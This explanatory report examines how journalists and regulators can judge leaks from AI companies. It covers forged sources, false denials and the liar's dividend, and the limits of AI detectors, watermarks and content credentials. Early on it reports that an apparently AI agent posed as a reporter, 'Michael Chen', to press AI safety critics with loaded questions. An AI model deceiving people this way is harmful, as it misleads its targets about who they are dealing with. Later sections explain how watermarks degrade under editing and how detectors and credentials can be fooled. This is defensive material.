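In the closest known case from the AI industry, the false reporter was apparently software. In April 2026 Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the AI policy group Encode, received a request for comment from "Michael Chen" of The Wire by Acutus, a news site. The questions were loaded, the article already had a title, and Chen offered only a written interview. Calvin told Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, a group that investigates AI companies. Johnston reported in *The reporters at this news site are AI bots* that he found no trace of a journalist by that name at Acutus.

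Pangram, a detector of AI-written text, classified 69% of the site's 94 articles as fully AI-generated and another 28% as partly so. The site's own code, which anyone could inspect in a browser, was better evidence. It included a button for generating a story draft and a field for questions that an "AI interviewer" should ask. Editing records exposed on the site show that the typical article was published ten seconds after its last correction, and that 42 articles were published while the site's automated reviewer still marked them as needing revision. Johnston concluded that Chen was probably an AI agent. The code shows that Acutus had tools for AI interviewing and drafting, but it doesn't rule out that a person sometimes wrote under Chen's name.

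Chen had approached other critics of the industry too. PauseAI's *Investigation reveals AI is being used to smear safety advocates* describes a February email about an article on "escalating anti-AI radicalism". Acutus also asked clients of a firm run by John Sherman, an AI safety advocate, whether they would keep working with him, then reported that one had "privately indicated" that it no longer did. An insider would have little reason to expect such a site to keep their information confidential.

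Johnston suspected that Leading the Future was paying for the site. Leading the Future is a super PAC, a US political fund that can raise and spend unlimited sums, and it opposes many state AI laws. Johnston's suspicion rested on links between the site and the super PAC. Patrick Hynes, president of the public relations firm Novus Public Affairs, had written or shared two of the only four X posts that linked to Acutus, and many articles suited Novus's clients. One of those clients was Targeted Victory, a consulting firm whose chief executive co-founded Leading the Future. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, is among the super PAC's largest donors.

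That argument includes no evidence of a payment for Acutus, and Futurism called the connection "not a smoking gun". PauseAI went further than the evidence when it wrote that the trail of ownership appeared to lead back to OpenAI. Obsolete quotes a reply from the super PAC Leading the Future, which said that it had not known about the platform and did not use it, but that an outside vendor apparently had, and that it had dismissed the vendor. The reply supports a link between Acutus and a vendor that Leading the Future was paying.

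OpenAI has denied funding or directing the super PAC Leading the Future, and says Brockman and his wife donated in a personal capacity. Transformer's *OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future* puts their donations at $25 million. It also quotes a text message in which Nathan Leamer, who runs the super PAC's sister organisation Build American AI, named OpenAI as one of four funders of his project. The super PAC's spokesman responded that neither the super PAC nor its affiliates had ever received money from OpenAI. Hynes and Novus do not appear to have replied publicly.

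Build American AI also admitted that one of its vendors had run several anonymous X accounts, Transformer reported. Obsolete describes two accounts that Johnston and the journalist Taylor Lorenz had connected to the organisation. "Doomers are dumb" mocked people who fear AI, while "John Doomer" pretended to be one of them and posted a picture of an assault rifle. A violent fake critic makes real critics easier to dismiss, whether or not the vendor intended that.

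The same trick could work against leaks. A company that expected a damaging document to leak could first circulate a crude forgery on the same subject, then expose it. There is no documented case of anyone doing this to discredit a later leak about an AI developer. The "John Doomer" account is only a loose parallel because it never claimed to have inside information.

### China-linked accounts that posed as users

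Foreign operators have also targeted the AI industry. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (June 2026) described two groups of ChatGPT accounts, probably from China, that the company had banned.

OpenAI called the first campaign "Data Center Bandwagon". Its operators used Chinese prompts to generate English comments and comic strips about data centres raising household electricity bills. They posted these on X, posing as Americans from various backgrounds and linking to genuine news reports. OpenAI believes they worked for a private Chinese technology company with provincial governments as clients. Many real Americans make the same complaint about their bills, and it could be true even though these speakers were fake.

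The second group produced cartoons and comments about US tariffs and technology policy. OpenAI linked it to X accounts that, from late 2025, claimed that someone had compromised their ChatGPT data and that this had harmed their lives. The company said these claims were entirely false and that its models had not written them. It based the link on behaviour, such as accounts from both groups quoting the same unrelated post within a few hours. OpenAI could not establish which institution the operators worked for.

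Most of the posts attracted little or no attention, and Axios' *China-linked operatives used ChatGPT to influence data centers debate* (2026) also reported that the campaigns did not appear effective. Outsiders can check the public posts, but only OpenAI can see the prompts and account records behind its findings about who wrote them. OpenAI was also a target of the second campaign, and it benefits if people associate opposition to data centres with China.

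### Why there may be no false employee on record

There appears to be no public evidence that a state or rival company has posed as an AI developer's employee to pass on a leak. The operators OpenAI described pretended to be customers and ordinary citizens, roles that require no badge or technical knowledge.

States and rivals have a clear motive to invent sources, since a convincing leak could damage a competitor's reputation or prompt an inquiry that delays its next model. OpenAI compared the false data claims with earlier Chinese campaigns that also used fake accounts to attack Western companies in an industry Beijing considered strategic, in that case rare earths. Creating a convincing false source is also not very hard. The delivery hoaxer fooled many people, and the operators behind "Bai" built a persona at least as elaborate to get into a mailbox.

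States and rival companies also have reasons not to invent an insider. Stolen memos are more persuasive than invented ones, so an attacker who can break into an employee's account may see no need for a false employee. A rival company would risk lawsuits and exposure by its own staff. Fake customers take less work for a state that only wants to spread suspicion.

Some attempts may have gone unnoticed or unattributed. Newsrooms rarely publish an account of every source they reject, and nobody has established who paid for hoaxes such as the false OpenAI advertisement. If each attempt had a one-in-five chance (an invented figure) of becoming public with its sponsor identified, five independent attempts would all stay hidden about 33% of the time (0.8⁵), and 20 attempts about 1% of the time. If the chance of exposure were only one in fifty, 20 attempts would all stay hidden about 67% of the time.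 The lack of known cases is reasonable evidence against a large, careless campaign but weak evidence against a few careful attempts.

### Why attribution is slow

Alecci received the first email from "Bai" in June 2025, and Citizen Lab published its findings ten months later. A single phishing email reveals little about its sender, so Brown and colleagues compared messages that several organisations had received and found the same servers and tracking images in them. This depended on the targets noticing the attacks and agreeing to share the messages. Around the time ICIJ began investigating, somebody deleted an X account connected to the emails, and the posts about Bai's escape disappeared from a second account.

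Intermediaries add to the delay. In the scheme that Taiwan's investigators described, a Taiwanese firm leased local LINE accounts to a company in Xiamen that allegedly worked for the Chinese state, so a target would see a local account. Technical traces may lead to the people sending the messages, but showing who hired them usually takes business records, a search or a cooperative witness. Similarly, anyone who looked at Acutus's code could see the automation, but its funding could only be inferred until a super PAC blamed a vendor.

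Governments with far greater powers can also take years to publicly attribute an attack. In June 2017 the head of France's cybersecurity agency said the attack on the Macron campaign was so simple that almost anyone could have carried it out. The United States charged Russian military intelligence officers over it in October 2020. France did not publicly blame the same service until April 2025, almost eight years after the election.

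A newsroom has to decide about a leak within days or weeks, usually without knowing who might be behind it. It can still reject a false source, as Newton did. Identifying a hostile sponsor also wouldn't prove a leak false, since many of the Macron emails were genuine.

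## Genuine leaks dismissed as fake

Each forgery that makes the news also makes it easier for companies to convince some people that a genuine leak is fake. Law professors Chesney and Citron (2019) coined the term "liar's dividend" in *Deep Fakes* for the advantage a person gains by dismissing real evidence as fake, because people know that fakes exist.

### Why a false denial can pay

Chesney and Citron argued that someone caught out by a genuine recording can deny it with little risk, because people know that convincing fakes are possible and most cannot check whether a particular file is one. Teaching the public about deepfakes also teaches people to doubt real recordings, they concluded, so successful warnings increase the liar's dividend. They also considered a riskier tactic, in which the liar fabricates evidence that contradicts the accusation. Someone could similarly doctor a copy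 of a real file until a detector flags it as AI-made.

A case from Sudan suggests that audiences don't check whether a recording is real. In March 2024 an Israeli news presenter posted an AI-made recording in which the country's military leader supposedly discussed attacking civilians. According to *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (2026), only 10.3% of the comments raised the possibility that AI was used. People mostly judged the recording by who had posted it and whether it fitted their politics, and they could reject a real recording on the same grounds.

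A denial can be useful even if nobody believes it. *Synthetic Doubt and the Integrity of Digital Proof* (2026) argues that at the International Criminal Court, a claim of fakery can have procedural value without persuading the judges. A company that calls a memo fake just before publication may likewise delay the story while the newspaper checks again.

For companies, the weakest part of the argument is the assumption that denial carries little risk. If a chief executive falsely disowns a memo that 2,000 employees received, any of them could expose the lie, which may be one reason Amodei acknowledged his angry post within a day. The risk is much smaller if only five people saw the document, so the liar's dividend is largest for the leaks that are already hardest to corroborate.

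Readers can make false denials less effective by giving all denials less weight. For example, if a leak is equally likely to be genuine or forged, and companies call 90% of forged leaks fake but only 10% of genuine ones, a denial lowers the probability that the leak is genuine from 50% to 10%. If companies also call 60% of genuine leaks fake, a denial lowers it only to 40%. These figures are invented, but they show that false denials are more convincing when they are rare.

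### Experiments on false denials

*The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024) tested the idea in five experiments with 15,287 American adults between February 2021 and November 2022. Participants learned about real scandals in which one of four former politicians, two from each party, had made an offensive or embarrassing remark. Of these, 11,820 read about the scandal and 3,467 watched a video. In four of the experiments, some participants then saw no reply from the politician, while others read the politician's false claim that the story was misinformation. The politician stressed how hard it is to know what is true in one version of the claim and blamed political opponents in the other.

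When the scandal was reported in text, the first version raised support for the politician by 0.17 standard deviations and the second by 0.21. In the first experiment, the share of people who opposed the politician fell from about 44% to 32–34%. Even supporters of the other party became less hostile, so party loyalty cannot explain the whole effect.

Three of the four video tests found no significant gain. The fourth, run just after the November 2022 US elections, found a gain of 0.14 standard deviations when politicians blamed opponents. Only 8% of participants had never heard of deepfakes by then, compared with 22% in the first experiment, but Schiff and colleagues could not tell whether the gain came from greater awareness of deepfakes, the election or a different pool of participants. Politicians in the video tests had to allege a deepfake, while those in the text tests only had to call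 a story false, which may be easier to believe.

Most leaks from AI developers are text, the format in which false denials worked. But mentioning misinformation may add little to an ordinary denial. In an experiment with 2,996 people, claiming misinformation produced 0.10 standard deviations more support than apologizing, while its 0.06 advantage over a simple denial was not statistically significant. In another experiment, a fact-check rejecting the claim removed the politician's gain, which was small to begin with.

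A newer experiment did find that politicians benefited from falsely calling a real video fake. Grohmann, Halle and Appel (2026), in *Deepfake! A Liar’s Dividend for Audiovisual Material*, showed 182 people in a German sample a genuine clip of one of two US state politicians slurring their words, and told them that the speaker was allegedly drunk. Participants then read either an apology or a false claim that the clip was a deepfake. On a seven-point scale of leadership ability, the two politicians scored 4.39 and 4.07 when they lied, and 2.97 and 3.01 when they apologised.

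The two results are compatible because Schiff and colleagues compared denials of video evidence with silence, while Grohmann and colleagues compared them with an apology. An apology may lower a politician's rating by itself. In Grohmann and colleagues' analysis, the belief that the video was manipulated accounted for only 0.20 of the 1.22-point gap. Their experiment had no group in which the politician said nothing, so it cannot separate the effect of the false denial from that of the apology.

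Clark and Lewandowsky (2026), in *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, came closer to testing whether warnings cause doubt. They showed participants a real video in which an actor playing a local official admitted to a bribe. On a scale from −3 to 3, viewers rated his guilt at 2.18 without a warning and at 1.49 after a general warning that deepfakes exist. The warning did not significantly change whether they thought the video was fake. Each group had only 39 people, but the result fits Chesney and Citron's worry that educating people about deepfakes also weakens genuine evidence.

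None of these experiments tested a company. In *Watch out for false claims of deepfakes, and actual deepfakes* (2024), Schiff, Schiff and Bueno extended their conclusion to "other public figures", but their participants had judged only former politicians, answering questions such as whether they would vote for them. A company also has to convince employees who know the truth and regulators who can demand the original file. But an anonymous insider cannot easily answer a false denial, since each new detail may help the employer identify them. The experiments make it plausible that a company could gain from a false denial, but they do not show how much.

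### The Claude Code leak

A false denial can also come from someone unconnected with the company. On 31 March 2026 Anthropic released a version of Claude Code, its AI programming assistant, that included some internal source code. Anthropic said that human error in packaging the release caused the leak and that no sensitive customer data was exposed (Thompson, 2026, *Leak of Anthropic's "Claude Code" Source Code*). It also asked GitHub to take down copies of the code.

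On 2 April an X user announced that Anthropic had "just confirmed" that the leak was an April Fools' stunt. The user's evidence was part of a screenshot resembling a Claude blog entry, and a longer version of the screenshot appeared on Reddit the same day. The fake entry, headed "We Leaked Nothing: An Exercise in Controlled Chaos", claimed that staff had invented the code and planted the nearly 3,000 files Fortune had reported on days earlier. Its writer also apologised, in Anthropic's name, to the security researchers who had spent a weekend analysing them.

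The code contained 44 feature flags (switches that turn functions on or off) and internal codenames, which were evidence that the leak was genuine. In the fake entry, the forger described them as details invented to fool reporters. Anyone who accepted that explanation could dismiss every further detail in the same way.

Thompson, a fact-checker at Lead Stories, could not find out who had written the text, but Anthropic confirmed by email that the leak was real. Anthropic had also requested a takedown, which it would have had little reason to do if it had wanted the code to spread. The X post also claimed that Anthropic's Mythos model was made up, but the company had already admitted testing a new model, and it gave Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations that same month.

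Chesney and Citron worried about people who deny evidence against themselves. Here Anthropic rejected a story that would have made two embarrassing mistakes look deliberate. A less candid company could have gained the liar's dividend without lying, by keeping quiet while strangers claimed its leak was deliberate.

Hameleers and Marquart (2023), in *It's Nothing but a Deepfake!*, tested a similar third-party denial by showing people an authentic political speech about the European Union's Green Deal and a fabricated fact-check that called it either misinformation or a deepfake. Among the 788 people who completed both rounds, the false fact-checks made the speech less credible. The effect lasted three days, and it also appeared when people saw the fact-check three days after the speech. Participants found the accusation of misinformation more believable than that of a deepfake, so someone trying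 to discredit a real memo might do better to say it contains errors than to call it an AI forgery.

Falsely labelling strong evidence as fake does not always discredit it. Clark and Lewandowsky told 38 viewers that the real bribery video was a deepfake, and 25 of them still judged the official guilty because of what he said in it.

### Altman's "fake news" reply

In October 2024 The Verge, a technology news site, reported that OpenAI planned to launch a model called Orion by December. According to Neowin's *Sam Altman slams "fake news" about OpenAI's next big model* (2024), The Verge also reported that selected developers would get the model before ChatGPT users, that Microsoft was preparing to host it as early as November, and that OpenAI researchers had held a happy hour in September to celebrate the end of its training. Sam Altman replied on X with "fake news out of control", and The Decoder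 (2024) reported that he also called the story "random fantasy".

Altman did not say which claims were false. OpenAI later confirmed that the model would not launch that year, disputing the date but not the model's existence. Windows Central (2024) cautioned that the denial did not make the whole report wrong. The fact-checking site Fact Crescendo was less careful, concluding that OpenAI's statements thoroughly refuted a December launch and suggesting that the Orion "rumour" might have come from misunderstandings or unverified information.

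In February 2025 Altman wrote that OpenAI had used the name Orion internally for GPT-4.5, which the company released later that month to developers and to ChatGPT's highest-paying subscribers. The Verge had the codename right but the launch date wrong, and the release did not begin with developers alone. OpenAI may have planned a December launch and then changed its schedule, as companies often do. The release also does not settle the claims about Microsoft and the happy hour. Altman had reason to dispute the date, but "random fantasy" was a misleading description of a report about a real model.

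Altman was much more precise in January 2025, when he replied to rumours that OpenAI had secretly achieved AGI. "We are not gonna deploy AGI next month, nor have we built it," he wrote, according to Fortune (2025). Anyone could check the claim about deployment a month later, and an insider with contrary evidence could have challenged the claim that OpenAI had not built AGI.

Companies dispute leaks on several grounds, and only a denial of authenticity means that the artefact is fake:

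| What the company disputes | Example | What the company still accepts |
|---|---|---|
| Authenticity | Anthropic said that the picture of Claude banning a user was not real | Nothing in the picture |
| Accuracy | Meta called its estimate of revenue from scam advertisements "rough and overly-inclusive" | Its staff produced the estimate |
| Timing | OpenAI said that Orion would not launch in 2024 | The model may exist |
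| Interpretation | Anthropic called the Claude Code leak a packaging error, not a security breach | The code got out |

A reporter who receives a vague denial can ask whether the document exists, whether an employee wrote it and which sentence is wrong. Even a specific answer may address only part of the allegation, as when Meta denied training Llama 4 on test sets. A refusal to answer proves little, because many companies decline to discuss any internal document, real or forged.

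### Which mistake is worse

A recipient who cannot authenticate a leak may believe a forgery or ignore a true warning. Chesney and Citron expected deepfakes to make both mistakes more common in journalism. They thought hoaxers would try to trick newsrooms into reporting fakes, and editors who feared being fooled would hesitate to report real events.

People who consider believing a forgery the worse mistake can point out that corrections don't fully repair the damage. In an experiment with 2,085 people, Dan (2025, *Deepfakes as a Democratic Threat*) found that fake scandal videos harmed an innocent politician's reputation and that fact-checks reduced the harm. Clark and Lewandowsky also made a deepfake of the bribery confession. Of 47 viewers who had been warned and believed the video was fake, 21 still relied on it to judge the official guilty, although some may have been following the fictional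 story. A false report about an AI company could similarly do lasting damage to the reputations of the engineers it names. It would also give the company an example to cite when it denies the next true leak. By contrast, a newspaper that holds back a true story can still publish it when another source comes forward.

The argument is weaker for forged memos, because Dan found no substantial damage from text-only fakes. Schiff and colleagues found that false denials worked best against text. If both results applied to leaks from AI companies, a forged memo might do less harm than a false denial of a real one. But the two experiments measured different things, and the food-delivery hoax showed that a text can persuade a very large audience.

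The opposing case is that a newsroom may never learn it dismissed a genuine leak, whereas it will soon hear from the company if it publishes a forgery. Editors therefore regret false stories much more often than missed ones, regardless of which do more harm. Waiting for another source may also be futile if only five people saw an experiment and the one who spoke up no longer trusts reporters. If the leak concerns a dangerous flaw in a model about to launch, the warning could become useless within days.

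The better choice depends on what the recipient is about to do. Let p be the probability that the leak is true, F the cost of acting on it if it is false, and M the cost of ignoring it if it is true. Acting has the lower expected cost when p × M is greater than (1 − p) × F, which means when:

p > F / (F + M)

The costs below are invented, in arbitrary units:

| Decision | F | M | Act if p is above |
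|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a claim that a company inflated a test score | 20 | 5 | 80% |
| Publish a claim that a model about to launch evades its controls | 60 | 60 | 50% |
| Open a confidential inquiry into the test score | 1 | 4 | 20% |
| Open a confidential inquiry into the model | 2 | 48 | 4% |

Higher stakes lower the threshold for opening a confidential inquiry much more than the threshold for publishing. An inquiry does little harm if the leak is false, whereas publishing a false alarm about a dangerous model does more damage than publishing a false story about a test score. In the earlier example, a source with a report that 40% of hoaxers could forge had about a 24% chance of being genuine. If genuine sources were always right, that would be enough to open an inquiry into either claim but not to publish either story.

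A forger can exploit a low threshold for investigation by making the allegation more alarming. If a regulator investigated every leak that mentioned a catastrophe, hoaxers would learn to mention one, and the probability that any such leak was genuine would fall. A grave allegation is therefore a reason to check sooner, but it doesn't make the source more credible. The regulator could start by demanding one original record from the company, which an outside forger cannot alter.

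An inquiry also does little harm only while it stays confidential. Once a regulator announces it, many people will treat it as an accusation, and a rival that forged the leak may get the delay it wanted. A reporter can begin checking without formal grounds but cannot compel the company to answer, so the reporter may spend weeks on a leak and still not have enough evidence to publish. The formula also omits the risk of exposing a genuine source.

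## Detectors, watermarks and content credentials

A reporter who cannot force a company to answer can still run the file through a detector or look for a watermark like the one in the delivery hoaxer's badge. Some files have content credentials, which are signed records of a file's origin and edits. All three give evidence about how a file was made, but not about who the source is or whether a memo's contents are true.

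### What a detector measures

A detector gives a text, picture or recording a score for how likely it is that AI made it. Developers train it on many human-made and AI-made examples until it can tell them apart by features such as recurring phrases or faint patterns in the pixels. It has no access to the file's history, so its score reflects only how closely the file resembles its training examples.

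The Verge ran the 586-word Reddit post from the food-delivery hoax through eight tools, and Slashdot quotes the results. Among the five dedicated detectors, Copyleaks, GPTZero and Pangram rated the post as probably AI-written, while ZeroGPT and QuillBot rated it as human-written. The other three tools were general chatbots. Gemini and Claude rated it as probably AI-written, and ChatGPT was undecided. These chatbots have no memory of what they wrote for other users, so their answers were guesses from style. Nobody has established how the hoaxer wrote the post, so the test doesn't show which tools were right.

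The accuracy of image detectors depends heavily on the test. *Media Integrity and Authentication* (Young, Vaughan and colleagues, 2026), a Microsoft report, estimates that the company's own detectors could be about 95% accurate when images come from known generators and nobody has altered them to fool a detector. It cites research in which off-the-shelf detectors scored below 70% on harder material. Deliberate attacks have reduced the share of deepfakes that some detectors catch to below 70%, and in some cases below 30%. In Microsoft's experiments, training a detector on attacked images cut the attacks' success rate from 41% to 2%. But a forger may use a method that the detector's developers did not anticipate, or a generator that the detector handles badly, as happened in the experiment on document images.

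Audio detectors have to handle different languages, accents, ages, microphones and compression, and Young and colleagues describe the problem as difficult. Even the detectors that agreed about the supposed Vance recording differed in their confidence. Vendors of text detectors publish accuracy figures, but these are hard to compare. Garina (2026), in *The EU's AI Transparency Code of Practice, Explained*, notes that there are no common benchmarks yet and that forensic detection does not yet count as reliable enough for the European Union's marking rules.

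### When a good detector misleads

Even an accurate detector raises many false alarms when most files are real. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 files are fake, and that a tool catches 95% of the fakes and wrongly flags 5% of the real files. It flags 95 fakes and 45 of the 900 real files, or 140 in total, so only 68% of the flagged files are fake. A reporter who rejected everything the tool flagged would discard 45 genuine files. The same tool gives very different results when the share of fakes changes:

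| Fakes among 1,000 files | Files flagged | Share of flagged files that are fake | Share of unflagged files that are fake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 59 | 16% | 0.05% |
| 100 | 140 | 68% | 0.6% |
| 500 | 500 | 95% | 5% |
| 800 | 770 | 99% | 17% |

The last row matches the earlier hypothetical newsroom, where four out of five supposed insiders were false. In that case, a file that passes the detector still has about a one-in-six chance of being fake. Young and colleagues point out that such misses do the most harm when a detector has a good reputation, because people trust its results.

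Running several detectors makes a false alarm more likely. If five tools each wrongly flag 5% of real files, and their mistakes are independent, a real file has a 23% chance of being flagged by at least one of them (1 − 0.95⁵). Someone who wants to dismiss a genuine memo can keep trying detectors until one flags it, then publish only that result. In practice the mistakes are not independent, because developers often train their tools on similar material, so agreement between five detectors is weaker evidence than five independent confirmations would be.

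The calculation also equates "AI-made" with "fake", which is a poor assumption for AI developers. Platformer reported that Boris Cherny, who created Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, said in December 2025 that it had written all of his code for the past month. Staff who write code this way probably draft memos with AI too. If AI helped write 60% of a company's genuine memos and 90% of forged ones (invented figures), even a perfect detector's finding of AI text would multiply the odds of forgery by only 90 / 60 = 1.5, raising a 10% chance of forgery to about 14%.

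A genuine insider may also use AI to avoid being identified. An employer can compare an anonymous message with years of an employee's emails, but asking a chatbot to rewrite or translate the message removes much of the personal style. Slashdot commenters suggested this as a possible innocent explanation for the delivery post. This is risky if the insider works for the company that runs the chatbot, since an OpenAI employee who pastes a draft into ChatGPT, for example, has sent it to OpenAI.

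The reporter should test the source's messages and the leaked document separately, because AI-written messages are weak evidence about whether the document is real. Before mentioning any detector result, the reporter can ask whether the source used AI, though a hoaxer can also claim to have used it to disguise their writing style.

### How SynthID works

Watermarks avoid some of the guesswork because the generator's developer hides a signal in the output. The best-known system is SynthID, from Google DeepMind. For pictures, one neural network makes changes to the pixels that are too small for people to see, and a second network recognises the pattern. The signal is spread throughout the picture, so it can survive cropping, compression or a screenshot. Newton used SynthID to check the supposed Uber Eats badge.

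A text watermark works through the choice of words instead. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) explains the one in Claude, a version of the SynthID-Text method that Google DeepMind published in 2024. A language model writes one word, or piece of a word, at a time. It calculates how likely each candidate is, then normally uses a random number to choose among them. For instance, either "overcast" or "grey" could follow "The weather today was cold and". With the watermark on, the random number comes from a secret key and the previous few words. Each word still comes up about as often as it otherwise would, so readers don't notice the watermark, but anyone with the key can check whether the word choices match it.

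A simplified version shows where the signal comes from. The key and the preceding words give every candidate word a 0 or a 1, as if by tossing a coin. The model draws two candidates according to their usual probabilities and keeps the one with a 1, or either of them if they tie. When the draws are different words, the winner has a 1 three times in four, because it has a 0 only if both do. When both draws are the same word, the winner has a 1 half the time. That gives:

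expected share of 1s = 1/2 + 1/4 × (probability that the two draws differ)

If "overcast" and "grey" are equally likely, the draws differ half the time, and the expected share is 62.5%. After "Isaac Newton's most famous work was called Principia", only "Mathematica" is right, so the draws never differ and the share stays at 50%, as in text without a watermark.

A watermark is easier to detect in longer text, just as a biased coin is easier to spot after more tosses. Over 200 choices like "overcast" or "grey", marked text would have about 125 ones and unmarked text about 100, and chance typically shifts the total by about 7. Over 40 choices, the totals would be about 25 and 20, and chance shifts them by about 3, so the difference is too small to be conclusive. The real system holds many such contests for every word, which strengthens the signal, but it still needs enough text and enough freedom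 in word choice. Claude has little of that freedom when it writes code or lightly proofreads text, but plenty when it translates, because it then chooses every word.

Editing removes a larger share of the watermark signal than of the words, because checking a word choice also requires the words before it. If each choice depends on the previous four words and someone replaces a quarter of all words at random, the probability that all five words needed for a check survive is 0.75⁵, or about 24%.

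### Reading a positive or negative result

OpenAI has published figures for its text watermark, textGrain. According to Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*, the detector catches about 80% of 200-token passages (about 150 words) when set to wrongly flag 1% of unmarked text. After someone changes a quarter of the words, it catches 17%.

At these rates, a positive result is informative, but a negative one often isn't. Suppose a checker thinks a person and ChatGPT, with its watermark on, are equally likely to have written a passage. If the passage is unedited, a positive result raises the probability that ChatGPT wrote it from 50% to about 99% (80 / 81), and a negative result lowers it to about 17% (20 / 119). If somebody has changed a quarter of the words and the false alarm rate is still 1%, a positive result raises the probability to 94%,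 but a negative result lowers it only to 46%.

A long document gives the checker more passages to test. An 18-page report like the delivery hoaxer's might contain 7,200 words, enough for 48 passages of 150 words. If ChatGPT had written all of it with the watermark on, about 38 passages would test positive. In reports of that length written by people, about one passage would test positive for every two reports. Even if a quarter of the words in the ChatGPT report were changed throughout, about 8 of its 48 passages would test positive. Text watermarks are therefore much more useful for catching forged reports than forged Slack messages, which are usually too short to carry a readable signal.

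A negative result is weaker still if the forger could have used a generator without a watermark. The main companies differ in what they mark:

| Company | Text | Images | Audio | Who can check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | SynthID | SynthID | SynthID | Anyone can check an image by uploading it to Gemini |
| OpenAI | textGrain for eligible users in the EU; optional for API customers anywhere | SynthID and content credentials | SynthID | Anyone can check images, audio and PDFs; access for text starts with researchers |
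| Anthropic | A version of SynthID-Text, worldwide | Content credentials | No native audio | Anyone can check credentials; approved organisations, including news media, can check text |

The information on Google's coverage comes from a United Nations University summary. OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) explains that the company added SynthID to its images in May 2026 and to its audio in July. OpenAI began watermarking text in October. Abu-Fadel's *OpenAI starts text watermarking in ChatGPT and Codex for EU users* (2026) reports the limits on where the text watermark applies, and OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* (2026) describes text watermarking as an early technology with significant limitations.

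Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* lists text watermarks for models as old as Claude Opus 3. On several older models, the watermark is unreliable if a developer has changed the settings that control how randomly the model picks words. Text that Claude wrote before Anthropic added the watermark is unmarked, so a memo forged with Claude in early 2026 would pass the check. Models that people download and run themselves may have no watermark either. For similar reasons, OpenAI's image checker gives an inconclusive result when it finds nothing.

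Checking a mark can also reveal the leak to the developer. OpenAI runs its checker on its own website, and Anthropic controls the detector for Claude's text. A reporter who uploads a leaked OpenAI memo to OpenAI's page sends the company a copy before publication, possibly with details that point to the source. Content credentials are safer to check because any software that supports the standard can read them without the developer's involvement.

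### Marks on genuine files

A genuine file can pick up an AI mark when someone edits it with an AI tool. If an employee had asked a Google tool to black out the name and photograph on a real badge, Gemini might have given Newton the same answer, because an AI editor can redraw a whole picture to change one part. Uber later ruled out that explanation by saying, in a statement Slashdot also quotes, that badges with the Uber Eats brand do not exist. A reporter who finds a mark should therefore ask what the source did to the file and whether an earlier copy exists.

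Somebody may also add a mark on purpose. Young and colleagues call this a reversal attack, which makes real material look synthetic or synthetic material look real. In one scenario, an attacker uses an AI tool to make a trivial change to a real photograph. The tool correctly records that AI modified the picture, but a crude checker shows viewers only that AI was involved. A company or its supporters could use the result to dismiss a genuine leak. Young and colleagues recommend that checkers show which area changed and a thumbnail of the earlier version, so viewers can see whether the edit mattered.

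Attackers can also remove watermarks, and sometimes forge them. Young and colleagues expect the most capable attackers, such as states, to defeat every current method. A reporter's best protection against forged watermarks is to keep the file exactly as it arrived, because a watermark in a later copy proves nothing about an earlier file without one.

### Inside a content credential

Content credentials follow an open standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), which Microsoft co-founded and whose steering committee includes OpenAI. A camera, editing program or AI generator attaches a record called a manifest to the file. The manifest contains assertions, which are statements such as the time of capture, the device, or the fact that AI filled in part of the picture. It also contains a hash, a short value calculated from the file's data that changes if anyone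 alters the data. The signer then uses a secret key to add a digital signature covering all this, and includes a certificate that identifies the key's owner.

Software that checks content credentials first looks for a manifest. It then verifies the signature and confirms that the signer's certificate is on a trust list of approved signers. It also recalculates the file's hash and compares it with the one in the manifest. If every check passes, the file has not changed since the certificate's owner signed it.

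A valid C2PA signature does not prove that the assertions about a photograph are true, and even accurate assertions do not prove that a document in the photograph is genuine. Someone could type a false memo, open it on a laptop and photograph the screen with a C2PA camera. The signature would be valid and every assertion accurate, because the camera did take that picture at that time. The credential would rule out an AI-generated photograph, but not a false memo.

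The information a camera signs can also be false. In 2025 Nikon added C2PA signing to its Z6III camera. A user found that the camera's multiple-exposure mode, which overlays pictures, could produce a signed image from an unsigned picture taken with a different camera. Nikon suspended the service in September and revoked the certificates it had issued. Revocation lets people who check a picture later know not to trust its certificate, but it doesn't distinguish false pictures from genuine ones signed with the same certificate.

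Young and colleagues think this kind of weakness is hard to avoid on devices the user controls. The owner of a personal computer can usually change any program on it, including the one that writes the assertions. Phones protect the signing software better, and a company that generates and signs a picture on its own servers can protect it better still. The C2PA standard now assigns security levels to certificates, but websites have not agreed on how to show those levels to viewers.

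### What happens when someone forwards the file

A screenshot is a new file, so it has none of the original's credentials. Many social media sites remove credentials from uploaded pictures. Others compress the picture, which changes its data, so the hash no longer matches even though nobody tampered with the content. Leaks usually pass through several apps before anyone examines them, so a missing or broken credential is normal.

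A watermark can help recover the manifest after the attached copy is gone. The signer keeps another copy in a database and hides its reference number in the picture, so that a checker can look it up. Young and colleagues worked through 60 combinations of results from credentials, watermarks and fingerprints (values for finding similar-looking files). Only 20 gave high confidence, and in all of them the file's hash still matched the one in the manifest. A screenshot's hash would not match, so the recovered manifest may show where the picture came from, but not whether somebody changed a number in it before taking the screenshot.

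Internal documents seldom have credentials. The standard supports Office files and PDFs, but the program that saves the file has to create and sign a manifest, and a company has little reason to set this up for memos it never intends to publish. Signing memos would also make a leaked one harder to deny. A chat message is a row in a database, with no file to attach a manifest to, and text copied out of a file loses any manifest the file had. A credential is therefore most likely to appear on a photograph the source took or on a forgery that came straight from an AI tool.

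### How a credential can expose a source

The same details that make a credential useful to a checker can identify an insider. A manifest may state the camera model and the exact time of the photograph. The time alone could identify the source if the company's door records show who was in the room then. An editing program may also store a thumbnail of the unedited picture, so a source who crops out a desk or a reflection might still send the reporter a small copy of what they cut.

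Microsoft notes that C2PA signing currently relies on X.509 certificates, the kind that websites use to prove their identity. This creates another risk, because a certificate that belongs to one person or device can link an anonymous photograph to its owner or to other pictures the owner has published. Microsoft has released a prototype that aims to let a checker confirm that a picture is authentic without learning who signed it.

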